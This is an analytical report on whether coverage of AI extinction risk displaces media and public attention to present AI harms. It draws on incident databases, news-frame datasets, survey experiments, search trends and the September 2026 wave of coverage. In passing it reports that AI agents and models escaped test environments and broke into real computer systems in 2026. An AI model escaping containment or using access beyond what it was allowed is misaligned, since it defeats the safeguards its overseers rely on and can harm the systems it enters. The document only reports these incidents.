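The monitor held about 16,133 entries on 30 June 2026 and 19,565 on 3 December, an increase of 22 a day. Some of the new entries were older events, because the OECD was also relabelling its older material. It had switched its classification method from traditional machine learning to language models in November 2024. Until the relabelling is complete, part of any rise between, say, 2022 and 2025 could come from the new method.

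The OECD states on the monitor's front page that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have "gone down as a share of all AI news". This share is calculated from the number of AI events, not articles. The fall is probably slight, since the rate was still roughly stable at the beginning of 2026.

When total AI coverage grows very fast, one would expect the number of articles on a topic to rise even as their share falls. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* reports that media attention to AI rose tenfold in the six months after ChatGPT's launch. The pattern also appeared before ChatGPT. *Contending Frames*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes an analysis of more than 4,000 articles published between 2012 and 2019. The number that portrayed AI as a race between rivals kept growing, but their share of AI articles peaked in 2015.

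The number of stories on present harms rose, which is evidence against the strongest crowding-out claim, that extinction stories made such reporting shrink. It might still have grown faster without the extinction stories.

The falling share is no better as evidence for crowding out. If extinction stories make up a fraction *x* of AI news and simply add to it, they lower every other subject's share by that same fraction:

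$$\text{share with extinction stories} = (1 - x) \times \text{share without them}.$$

Extinction stories made up about 2.8% of AI news in the 27-country corpus. At that level, a subject that would otherwise have had 20% of AI news would have had 19.4%, even if editors dropped no articles about it. Extinction stories would have to make up a tenth of all AI news to reduce that share to 18%. They could therefore explain a slight fall in the share of stories about incidents, but so could the far more numerous stories about products, investment and company results.

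Critics could make a stronger complaint, that reporting on present harms has not kept up with the harms themselves, and neither figure is enough to test it. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* warns that the OECD's rising counts of reported incidents reflect how much attention journalists pay, how widely people use AI, and how often each use causes harm, without separating the three. If harms quadrupled while reported incidents tripled, the press would be covering a smaller fraction of harms even though coverage grew. Researchers can't check this because nobody has a count of actual incidents to compare with the reported ones.

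### Which harms gained and lost

Total coverage can also grow while some harms drop out of the news. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. As shares of coverage, some themes grew over time, some came and went, and others declined.

Because each theme's coverage is measured as a share of one total, a surge in deepfake stories lowers the other themes' shares even if the number of articles about them stays the same. Deepfakes are themselves a present harm, so a theme whose share fell for this reason was not displaced by coverage of extinction risk. Critics who want more reporting on biased software might still object to the shift.

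*What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reported that incidents involving AI-generated misinformation and discrimination decreased in 2025 in the AI Incident Database, which volunteers compile from news reports. Incidents overall were still rising, with more in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024. Those involving malicious users, especially scammers and people spreading disinformation, had risen eightfold since 2022. Cases in which chatbots fed people's delusions were also becoming more common.

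Reports of discrimination fell in number, not just in share, which is the closest the incident data comes to what the critics feared. But the timing does not fit their explanation. Later writers describe extinction warnings as prominent in 2023 and marginal afterwards. If those warnings had been holding back reports of discrimination, the reports should have recovered as the warnings faded.

Other explanations are at least as good. A language model sorted the incidents, and its developers had not yet fully validated it. It used the MIT list, which classes deliberate disinformation as malicious use, so some of the apparent drop in misinformation may reflect a shift from chatbot errors to deliberate falsehoods spread by people. The eightfold rise probably overstates the growth in malicious use. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, attribute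 the database's low intake in 2022 to limits on data collection, not a real decline in incidents, and a low starting point makes later growth look larger. Daniel Atherton, one of the database's editors, told Booth that closer media scrutiny also accounts for part of the overall increase.

News coverage also shifted from one harm to another before 2023. Chen and colleagues found that the few reports from 2015 and 2016 were mainly about sexist and racist search results, robots and self-driving cars. After 2018, coverage of robot mishaps declined while coverage of self-driving cars kept growing, and by 2019 journalists had turned to systems with wider social effects, such as predictive policing. Extinction was a minor subject in those years. Journalists seem to follow whichever systems people are using, so coverage of one harm can fall without extinction coverage displacing it.

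### Governance news month by month

The GDELT governance dataset contains 1,116,091 online articles published from November 2022 to June 2026. Its compilers selected articles that used one of 34 terms for generative AI and showed some sign of being about governance, such as a policy keyword. They then checked for six "frames", or angles on the subject: innovation, risk and safety, regulation, rights and privacy, economic competition and labour, and misinformation. An article counts under a frame if it contains one of the frame's keywords and a language model places its meaning closer to the frame than to the frame's opposite. The compilers assigned frames using the names and direct quotations that GDELT extracts, so they could miss a warning that a journalist paraphrased. About 41% of the articles fitted at least one frame.

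The dataset includes one value per frame for each of the 44 months, but its documentation gives no unit. The values could be averages of how often a frame's keywords occur, or percentages of some larger body of news. They cannot be fractions of articles, because some exceed 1. They also cannot be percentages of the dataset's articles. Since 41% of those articles have a frame, the six values would have to add up to at least 41 on average, but in no month do they add up to more than 4. As long as the unit stayed the same, each frame can be compared with itself over time, but a labour value that falls by half does not mean half as many articles about jobs.

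| Month | Risk and safety | Labour and competition | Rights and privacy | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| August 2023 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| September 2023 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| October 2023 | 1.63 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| December 2023 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| January 2024 | 1.52 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

The table as a whole does not suggest that coverage of risk crowded out coverage of present harms. Between September and October 2023, the value for risk quadrupled and the value for labour fell by 44%. But labour had been unusually high in September, and the fall returned it to its level in August, when risk was about a quarter as high as in October. Misinformation more than doubled in October, and rights and privacy also rose. In January 2024, when risk reached its second-highest value, labour and rights both reached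 their highest of the period.

Over the full 44 months, coverage of catastrophic risk rose from one month to the next 22 times and fell 21 times.

| Frame | Times it rose when risk rose (of 22) | Times it rose when risk fell (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Rights and privacy | 16 | 7 |
| Labour and competition | 14 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 10 | 13 |

If coverage of risk were displacing coverage of the other subjects within the same month, the other subjects should have risen mostly when risk coverage fell. Coverage of labour and rights rose mostly when it rose. Misinformation coverage rose slightly more often when risk coverage fell, but the difference is small enough to be chance. Misinformation coverage was highest in June and July 2024, in a year with many elections, and risk coverage happened to be falling in both months.

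The yearly averages don't resemble displacement either, because the other frames did not rise when risk fell. Between 2024 and 2025, the average value for risk fell by 44%, while labour fell by 25%, rights by 17% and misinformation by 62%.

### Why the monthly pattern doesn't settle the matter

The risk frame is a poor measure of extinction coverage because it combines existential concerns with all other harms, threats and safety risks. An article about a faulty medical chatbot could raise its value as much as one about human extinction. Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement both came in May 2023, yet the value fell from 0.41 in April to 0.31 in June, which suggests that extinction was not the frame's main component. The labour frame is also mixed. It includes competition between countries and companies, so a high value in a given month may reflect stories about the race with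 China.

Counts for different frames can also rise together because they share a cause. A single article about President Biden's wide-ranging executive order of October 2023 could count under several frames. A burst of such articles would increase the counts for all of them, even if stories about extinction and jobs were competing for space in the rest of the newspaper.

Extinction warnings can also lead to news about governance. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, found that Britain changed how it governed AI in response to a perceived crisis, with people describing AI as a threat to humanity. Coverage of the new policies would have appeared in the dataset under regulation and perhaps rights. In that case, extinction talk increased coverage of other subjects, but only the kind of coverage the dataset collects.

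The dataset may exclude the stories most at risk of displacement, because it includes only stories that mention a law or a regulator. If an editor cancelled an investigation of biased hiring software to make room for a feature on superintelligence, and the investigation would not have mentioned either, the cancellation would not affect the monthly values.

### The comparison a causal test would need

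Besides giving monthly values, the GDELT study compares how often the frames appeared before and after 11 milestones in AI governance. The periods on either side of a milestone were equal in length and stopped short of the neighbouring milestones. This helps tie a change to a date, but it does not show what would have happened without the milestone, and a new law or summit tends to prompt coverage of several subjects at once.

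A better test would compare newspapers that covered an extinction warning heavily with similar ones that barely covered it. Let Δ*E* be the increase in a group's extinction articles and Δ*P* the increase in its articles on present harms. The number of present-harm articles lost for each extinction article is then

$$d = \frac{\Delta P_{\text{light}} - \Delta P_{\text{heavy}}}{\Delta E_{\text{heavy}} - \Delta E_{\text{light}}}.$$

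In a hypothetical example, both groups of newspapers published an average of 40 articles a month on present harms before the warning. Afterwards, the heavy group published 44 and the light group 50. Extinction articles rose by 12 in the heavy group and by two in the light group. The heavy group therefore added six fewer articles on present harms than the light group and ten more on extinction, so *d* is 0.6. Reporting on present harms grew in both groups even though extinction coverage crowded some of it out, so the OECD's rising count can't rule out crowding out.

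The result would be convincing only if the two groups had followed parallel trends beforehand. Editors decide how much space to give a warning, and those who give it a lot may also be hiring AI reporters, which would hide crowding out, or chasing sensational stories, which would exaggerate it. The timing is also a problem because the pause letter came soon after GPT-4, and some newspapers would have responded more strongly to both.

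The test would need many newspapers, because a newspaper that publishes 40 articles a month on present harms could easily publish 34 or 46 the next month by chance. A drop of six at one newspaper would therefore be impossible to distinguish from normal variation. The test would also need articles labelled separately for extinction, bias, jobs and so on, since the broad frames in the GDELT dataset would combine the coverage that grew with the coverage it may have displaced.

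*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) borrows methods from disease surveillance to handle some of the remaining noise in incident data. Its model divides incidents by an estimate of how much people use the technology, corrects for the delay between an event and the report of it, and uses Google search data to separate real changes in risk from bursts of publicity. The first two steps would suit a test of whether extinction stories crowd out other coverage, but the third could spoil it. If extinction stories displace others by capturing the public's attention, adjusting for attention removes the effect being tested.

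Researchers would also have to decide in advance how to classify stories that belong in both categories. In 2026 AI agents from several leading companies escaped their testing environments. OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* treats these escapes as incidents that have already happened and notes that they fuelled the debate about slowing AI down. In a roundup of early 2026, the AI Incident Database (2026) likewise found a pronounced cluster of incidents involving agents, alongside the familiar deepfake scams. An article about an agent that breaks into a real company's systems reports a present harm and may also warn of a loss of control. Filing such articles only under catastrophic risk would make a month with many of them look like evidence that catastrophic risk crowds out present harms, while filing them under both would make the same month look like evidence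 against it. The safest course is to put these articles in their own category and run the comparison with and without them.

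## Whether attention to extinction lowers public attention to present harms

Reading headlines about extinction doesn't seem to make people worry less about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, at least not immediately afterwards. The main evidence is a set of three experiments with 10,800 people. They tested whether extinction stories crowd out readers' other worries, which is a separate question from whether they crowd out other news stories. If an editor dropped a story on bias to run a feature on superintelligence, readers who already worried about bias might go on worrying just as much. If the editor published both, readers might remember only the feature. Article counts are relevant to the question about news stories, and surveys to the question about readers' worries.

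### Five headlines and three ratings

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks, or its benefits. The fourth read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in topic but not in tone or politics.

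| Study | Date | Participants | What they rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | Capability |
| 2 | 21 May 2024 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Likelihood and impact |
| 3 | 13 June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | All three |

The participants came from Prolific, an online survey panel, and nobody took part in more than one study. To measure "capability", Hoes and Gilardi had them rate how likely AI was to cause a given problem or be capable of causing it. They came to think this question combined two things, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened.

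The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. The researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests some results will look significant by chance. The adjusted P value corrects for this. By convention, a result counts as significant if that value is below 0.05.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
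| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Present harms: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Present harms: likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Present harms: impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. The rating rose by 0.28 on a five-point scale, or 7% of the scale's range. If the headlines had distracted people from present harms, the ratings for those harms should have dropped, but they rose in six of the table's seven rows on present harms. Only one of those rises is statistically significant, so the safest reading is that the headlines left concern about present harms roughly unchanged.

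In Study 3, all groups rated present harms as more likely than existential ones and AI as more capable of causing present harms. They rated the impact of the two as about equal. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that people are "much more concerned" with immediate risks, which goes a little beyond these ratings, because someone can think extinction unlikely and still consider it the most important danger.

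The results are more mixed when people name their fears unprompted. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) collected fears about AI from 330 people representative of the US population. Lost jobs came up 144 times and misinformation 55 times. AI becoming uncontrollable came up 49 times, more often than bias (26) or privacy (17). Present harms as a whole came up far more often than loss of control, but mostly because of jobs.

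### The drop in Study 2

One result suggests that reading about extinction distracts people from present harms. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale. The adjusted P value was 0.051, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

The drop did not recur in Study 3. Its estimate of +0.11 and unadjusted P value of 0.45 imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.18 to +0.40, which is hard to reconcile with a true effect of −0.42. The simple average of the two studies is −0.16, with an interval of roughly −0.36 to +0.05. The average change in perceived likelihood is about +0.2. Extinction headlines may make present harms seem slightly more probable but slightly less grave, as when someone compares a biased loan decision with the end of humanity. Chance or differences between the studies could also explain the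 results. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and each participant in that study rated one randomly chosen statement of each type, whereas those in Study 3 rated all the statements.

The paper's title is therefore more definite than its results justify, since they rule out a large drop in concern but not a small one. Hoes is more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she says that talking about distant dangers doesn't automatically make people less alert to current ones.

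### From five headlines to months of coverage

The ratings can't fully test an argument about finite attention, because a participant can give nine out of ten to both extinction and bias. A reader who is equally worried about two dangers may still have time to read about only one, or write to a senator about only one. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank the risks and to sign a petition for responsible AI development, which are closer to a real trade-off. But the paper's main text gives no separate results for either.

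The experiments also took place in 2024, after a year of extinction warnings, so they measured the effect of five more headlines. If the 2023 coverage had already lowered concern about present harms, it would have done so in the control group too, and comparing the groups would not reveal the drop.

Longer exposure can change minds much more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a talk and discussion at Harvard, where the audience's median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. People who already knew the subject well changed their views least. An audience that starts at 50% is not typical, and the reported changes concern only existential risk, so they don't show whether concern about present harms fell. They do show that a few headlines are a weak treatment. Reading about extinction every week for months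 could have a larger effect, in either direction, than any in Hoes and Gilardi's table.

No other team appears to have published a replication, but the paper has had some influence on the debate. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and well-known sceptic of AI hype, responded by admitting that he had been wrong about the distraction argument, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguishes distraction in individual opinion, which the experiments test, from distraction among the coalitions that lobby for policy. He thinks events have not supported the argument about coalitions either, and cites President Biden's 2023 executive order as a case where people worried about safety and people worried about ethics benefited from each other's efforts.

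Others consider that second question open. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review article, accepts that the experiments count against a simple form of distraction in individuals. It contrasts them with the argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential agendas for governing AI can leave documented harms in a "visibility gap". An official could neglect biased welfare software because the last three summits were about superintelligence, even if every voter still worried about the software. A survey of the public would not detect that neglect or what editors chose to leave out.

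### Searches, followers and grants in 2023

Google searches show what people look up unprompted. In late 2023, an analyst compared searches before, during and after that spring's burst of extinction coverage. The analyst works in AI governance and is closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics. Searches for most of those critics and their organisations were at least as high afterwards as before, as were searches for algorithmic bias, AI ethics and copyright.

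A general boom in AI could have lifted all these searches at once, so the analyst used a simple causal model to separate the effect of interest in extinction. In linear form, it is

$$Y = \beta X + \gamma A + u, \qquad X = \delta A + v,$$

where *Y* is search interest in, say, algorithmic bias, *X* is interest in existential risk, and *A* is interest in AI generally. The terms *u* and *v* stand for everything else that affects *Y* and *X*. The number of interest is *β*, the change in *Y* when *X* rises and *A* stays the same. If extinction distracts people from bias, *β* should be negative.

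The estimates use data from January 2022 onwards and are in standard deviations. An effect of 0.3 is modest because it would move a topic from a typical week to one busier than 62% of weeks. The last column compares average interest after the burst with average interest between ChatGPT's launch and the burst.

| Search topic | Effect of extinction searches (*β*) | 95% interval | Change after the burst |
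|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to 0.39 | +0.5 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | +0.1 | −0.16 to 0.30 | −0.5 |
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 | −0.1 |
| Joy Buolamwini | −0.1 | −0.24 to 0.13 | +0.3 |
| Timnit Gebru | +0.2 | −0.04 to 0.37 | +0.1 |
| Deborah Raji | −0.1 | −0.38 to 0.10 | +0.3 |
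| Meredith Whittaker | +0.1 | −0.06 to 0.35 | +0.6 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 | +0.3 |
| AI Now Institute | 0.0 | −0.13 to 0.29 | +0.9 |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | −0.1 | −0.36 to 0.13 | +0.3 |
| Alan Turing Institute | 0.0 | −0.26 to 0.17 | −0.2 |
| Partnership on AI | −0.1 | −0.30 to 0.03 | +1.0 |

Ten of the 14 intervals include zero. The intervals for Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League are entirely positive, and those for copyright and AI ethics are entirely negative. The analyst treated copyright as the one possible exception to the finding that attention to extinction did not distract from present harms, but gave it little weight because people search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI. That reason doesn't apply to "AI ethics", whose estimated effect is smaller but also negative. Searches for both topics rose a great deal after the burst,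 so attention to extinction at most slowed their growth.

The model works only if *u* and *v* are independent. Otherwise the estimate is off by

$$\frac{\operatorname{cov}(u, v)}{\operatorname{var}(v)},$$

which is positive if the same outside events raise interest in both subjects. The pause letter of March 2023 was such an event. It warned of runaway AI and also cited a paper by Bender and Gebru, so it could have sent people to look up both extinction and Bender, even if interest in one did nothing to cause interest in the other. Copyright could have the opposite problem, if lawsuits by artists and authors happened to make news in weeks when extinction did not. The analyst concedes that confounding of this sort is likely and calls the evidence weak.

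A check on the model gives another reason for caution. Interest in extinction should increase searches for people who warn about it, and the estimates were positive for Stuart Russell (0.3), Max Tegmark (0.2), Nick Bostrom (0.1) and Eliezer Yudkowsky (0.1). But Yudkowsky is among the best-known people who warn of extinction from AI, and had called in *Time* that March for a shutdown of AI development. If the estimated effect is only 0.1 for him, the method could easily miss a real effect on searches for Raji or the Ada Lovelace Institute.

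Prominent critics also gained Twitter followers faster during and after the burst than before it, and Whittaker, Narayanan and Bender each had a sudden jump around that time. Journalists often went to these critics for a second opinion on the extinction warnings, which may explain the increase. Someone who followed Whittaker for her reply to Geoffrey Hinton would also see her posts about surveillance. But some of the new followers may have been interested in the dispute rather than in the harms these critics work on.

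Buolamwini's complaint was partly about money, and the 2023 funding record is fairly reassuring on that point. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave her Algorithmic Justice League $0.57 million over five years. In August 2023, after the extinction warnings, it gave $1.33 million over three years, raising the yearly amount from about $114,000 to $443,000. The same month it gave Gebru's organisation, the Distributed AI Research Institute, $1.10 million over two years, up from $1.00 million over three. On 1 November ten American philanthropies announced that they would spend more than $200 million on AI's present harms, though they set no timeline.

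Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so the August awards may reflect decisions made before the warnings. They also come from one funder that already supported this work. The awards make it unlikely that funding for work on present harms stopped immediately, but they can't show how much these groups would have received if nobody had talked about extinction.

Search data covering a longer period raise the question of whether extinction ever drew much public attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by Philip Trippenbach and three co-authors, tracks worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the extinction statement came out, but remained very low throughout. The British government's AI Safety Summit that November barely affected them. Searches for "AI suicide" rose much higher in August 2025, after reports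 about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in a chatbot before he killed himself. Searches for "AI regulation", which had been near zero for four years, rose at the same time.

Searches for "AI extinction" had a second, smaller peak that August, which the four authors attribute to the suicide story. If they are right, news about a present harm drew attention to extinction, the reverse of what the critics feared. However, the phrase is a narrow measure, because it misses anyone who read about the extinction statement and searched for "Hinton" or "will AI kill us" instead.

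### Which warnings people would act on

When people have to choose between warnings about AI, they usually choose others over those about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, using 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four of the messages at random. For each question, they picked the message most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative, and the one least likely to.

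This forced choice measures a trade-off that the Hoes and Gilardi ratings do not, because respondents could not put every message first. The jobs theme scored highest on average, the children theme also did well, and existential risk came last. The paper's abstract calls existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

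Weapons of mass destruction, a catastrophic risk, ranked third, ahead of inequality and mental health, so the ranking does not simply put present harms above catastrophic ones. One odd message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, pulled the mental health average down. Without it, people picked that theme as best and worst about equally often. Each theme had only three messages, so a clumsy sentence can change a theme's rank. None of the six themes was bias, privacy or misinformation, so the test shows little about the harms that critics of doom coverage mention most.

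The scores are relative, so the extinction messages could have influenced some people and still come last. People also predict their own behavior poorly. In focus groups, the same researchers found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics, and tended to think it was up to them to retrain.

The authors are not neutral. Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, and the other two work for the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The paper's stated purpose is to find out how to mobilise people. All four take extinction seriously and hope that anger about jobs and children will lead to safety testing, audits and liability rules that would also reduce catastrophic risk. They had no obvious wish to find that extinction messages fail,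 but the result supports the strategy Seismic already favours.

The test is evidence against one assumption behind the distraction argument, that extinction always draws more public attention than the dangers it competes with. It did not measure distraction itself, because nobody checked whether reading an extinction message made the jobs messages less persuasive. The readership figures that Nirit Weiss-Blatt cites for frightening stories measure clicks, and people may well click on stories about extinction but sign petitions about jobs.

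A larger trial by Social Change Lab, a British research organisation, also distinguishes concern from action. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that the trial randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to material on different AI harms in March 2026 and measured their willingness to act. Safe to Say, a service that tests campaign messages, summarises the trial's main lesson as "salience ≠ mobilization" in *Every recommendation has been stress-tested. Here’s how*, meaning that getting people to notice a danger is not enough to make them act on it. If so, extinction could dominate public conversation for a while without drawing many campaigners away from other causes.

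Campaigners can warn about both present harms and future catastrophe. In July and August 2026 the polling firm Engagious played messages about AI to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), one narrative in favour of safety rules worked with all four groups. It began with jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy, then described an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, before turning to future catastrophe. Focus groups are small, and Engagious did not report how the catastrophe passage would have done alone. But the people who liked this message heard about both kinds of harm within a few minutes, and the catastrophe passage did not put them off the message about present harms.

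## The wave of extinction coverage in September 2026

In the second week of September 2026, the possibility that AI could kill everyone became a top story on American television. Within days, critics again complained that talk of doom distracts from AI's present harms. Nobody appears to have published a count of those weeks' coverage by type of risk, so it is unknown what share of AI news was about extinction or whether reporting on present harms fell.

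### From a resignation to the evening news

On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, and wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade".

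The next morning, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, had replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger also put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. According to Axios, his support made the warning "vastly more explosive". Hubinger still worked at Anthropic and ran research on the problem, so readers had less reason to suspect a grudge than they would with a departing employee.

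The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). By 13 September they had 169 million views. The blogger paddo calculated in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) that this was 28 times as many as Jan Leike's announcement got when he left OpenAI in 2024. Views overstate readership, because one person can account for several views and may scroll past a post without reading it.

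General news organisations covered the story within a day. On 9 September PBS News Hour ran a seven-minute segment, *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), with a *Wall Street Journal* reporter as the guest. The Associated Press connected the resignation to that summer's incidents, in which OpenAI and Anthropic models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. It also reported that Senator Bernie Sanders would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, which gave political reporters a reason to follow the story.

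Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", though he also published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building. He called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk made similar appeals. Three rival executives were now describing their own products as a possible threat to humanity, so the story was no longer one researcher's opinion of his former employers.

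On Monday 14 September, NBC's *Today* programme opened with the words "Doomsday warning!", and that evening both ABC and NBC led their newscasts with the story. These details come from conservative critics of the networks, in the Fox News column *BROADCAST BIAS* (2026) and in Bonilla's (2026) *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, written for NewsBusters, a site that campaigns against what it considers liberal bias. Their complaints of hysteria are opinion, but anyone with a recording can check which story came first. Bonilla calls it the night's "consensus top story" and credits CBS with a more balanced version.

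ABC led with extinction again the next evening, opening with President Trump, who had called the warnings a "hoax" and said that the only guardrail AI needs is a president with a high IQ. In the introduction that Fox News quotes, the anchor David Muir attributed the estimate of over 10% to "a former AI researcher". The estimate was Hubinger's, and viewers didn't learn that he was still in charge of safety research at Anthropic.

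These broadcasts contradict the claim that catastrophic risk is always marginal in AI news, since that would mean few lead stories even in busy months. Its average share of coverage could still be small.

The story continued for at least another three weeks. Coxon appeared on Fox News. At the end of September the White House held a summit on AI. When ABC and CBS criticised the lack of new regulation afterwards, Houck (2026) attacked them in *We Are DOOMED*, another NewsBusters article. In early October Josh Marshall, the editor of Talking Points Memo, was still writing about the "panic".

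### Why this resignation spread when others had not

Fortune compares Coxon's resignation with those of other safety researchers who publicly left leading AI companies: Leike and Ilya Sutskever in May 2024, and a researcher named Sharma in February 2026. It attributes much of the difference to data centres. In 2024 pollsters barely tracked opposition to them. Three trackers found that public opinion shifted in February and March 2026 from an even three-way split to a majority against. By September, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey disagreed that building data centres rapidly was a good thing, and 77% were worried about higher electricity rates.

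If Fortune is right, anger about a present harm made people more receptive to a warning about extinction. Attention to each subject would then have increased attention to the other, at least in that month. Axios also notes that Americans were growing unhappy with AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before extinction became a mainstream subject.

A handful of resignations is too few to establish the cause, though, and other things had changed. Models had broken into real systems in July, so the danger was easier to picture. Anthropic had also become much better known, which made a resignation there a bigger story. In *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, CARMA, a company that sells media monitoring, put Anthropic's share of the 2025 coverage of AI companies at 4%. CARMA put Anthropic's share at 17% for the first half of 2026, after the company's public disputes with the US government.

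### The charge of distraction returns

The critics in September agreed that the press or the industry was talking about the wrong thing but disagreed about whether the danger was real.

In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026), the technology journalist Karl Bode calls the coverage a "work of fiction" and says that Coxon and others offered no evidence. He thinks the press should instead have covered harms such as pollution, resource use, damage to workers and artists, and the automation of systems that already work badly. He says the press runs doomsday stories because they attract clicks without requiring journalists to challenge wealthy and powerful people.

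Bode argues partly against a claim that Coxon didn't make. Bode writes of software that has "gone sentient", whereas Coxon warned of systems that could hack anything and acquire power and resources, which they could do without being conscious. Bode's explanation also fits some of the coverage badly. If Houck describes the broadcasts correctly, ABC and CBS used the White House summit to criticise the government for failing to regulate a very rich industry.

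In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept on 14 September, Natasha Lennard (2026) set aside the question of whether the danger is real. She argued that, whatever the executives believe, talk of existential risk is "a highly convenient way" to avoid addressing known harms. She found the timing suspicious because the warnings came just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. Critics made a similar argument in 2023, but Lennard could point to a popular movement that stood to lose attention.

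The timing is only weak evidence that the coverage was a deliberate distraction. The week's coverage began with a resignation that embarrassed Anthropic shortly before it planned to sell shares to the public, and Axios reports that many people saw Hubinger's reply as a communications disaster. Others suspected fear marketing. Lennard's concern about the coverage's effect doesn't depend on her suspicion about the motive behind it.

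*They're Covering the Wrong AI Story* (Downes, 2026) summarises and quotes an essay by the media critic Jeff Jarvis, who thinks the real story is the philosophy of the people who run AI companies. He means a cluster of ideas about humanity's technological future that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. He accuses journalists of treating self-interested executives as experts and intellectuals. A newspaper that followed his advice would publish more about executives' beliefs, but not necessarily more about bias or lost jobs.

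Some complaints were about evidence rather than balance. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, quoted in Fortune (2026), accused Coxon of "vagueposting". She wanted specific instances of negligence that someone could correct, and feared that general alarm would lead to "terrible policy". In Talking Points Memo's *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators*, Marshall doubts the reliability of the people raising the alarm but agrees that this doesn't make the risks unreal.

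Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, accepts the danger and objects only to how much attention it gets. He told Axios that "obviously we should worry about the apocalypse", as quoted in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026), published on 2 November. But he worries that if panic about AI settles on extinction, people won't be able to discuss anything else, such as policies that would encourage companies to use AI to assist workers instead of replacing them.

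Mollick's version is the hardest to dismiss because it concerns how attention was divided, so showing that the risk is real does not answer it. The occasion for the interview was his new book about living with AI, but the headline and opening question were about extinction. Most of the text deals with jobs, schools, health care and how he uses AI. A count of headlines would record the article as being about doom, while a count that allowed several labels per article would also record it as being about employment.

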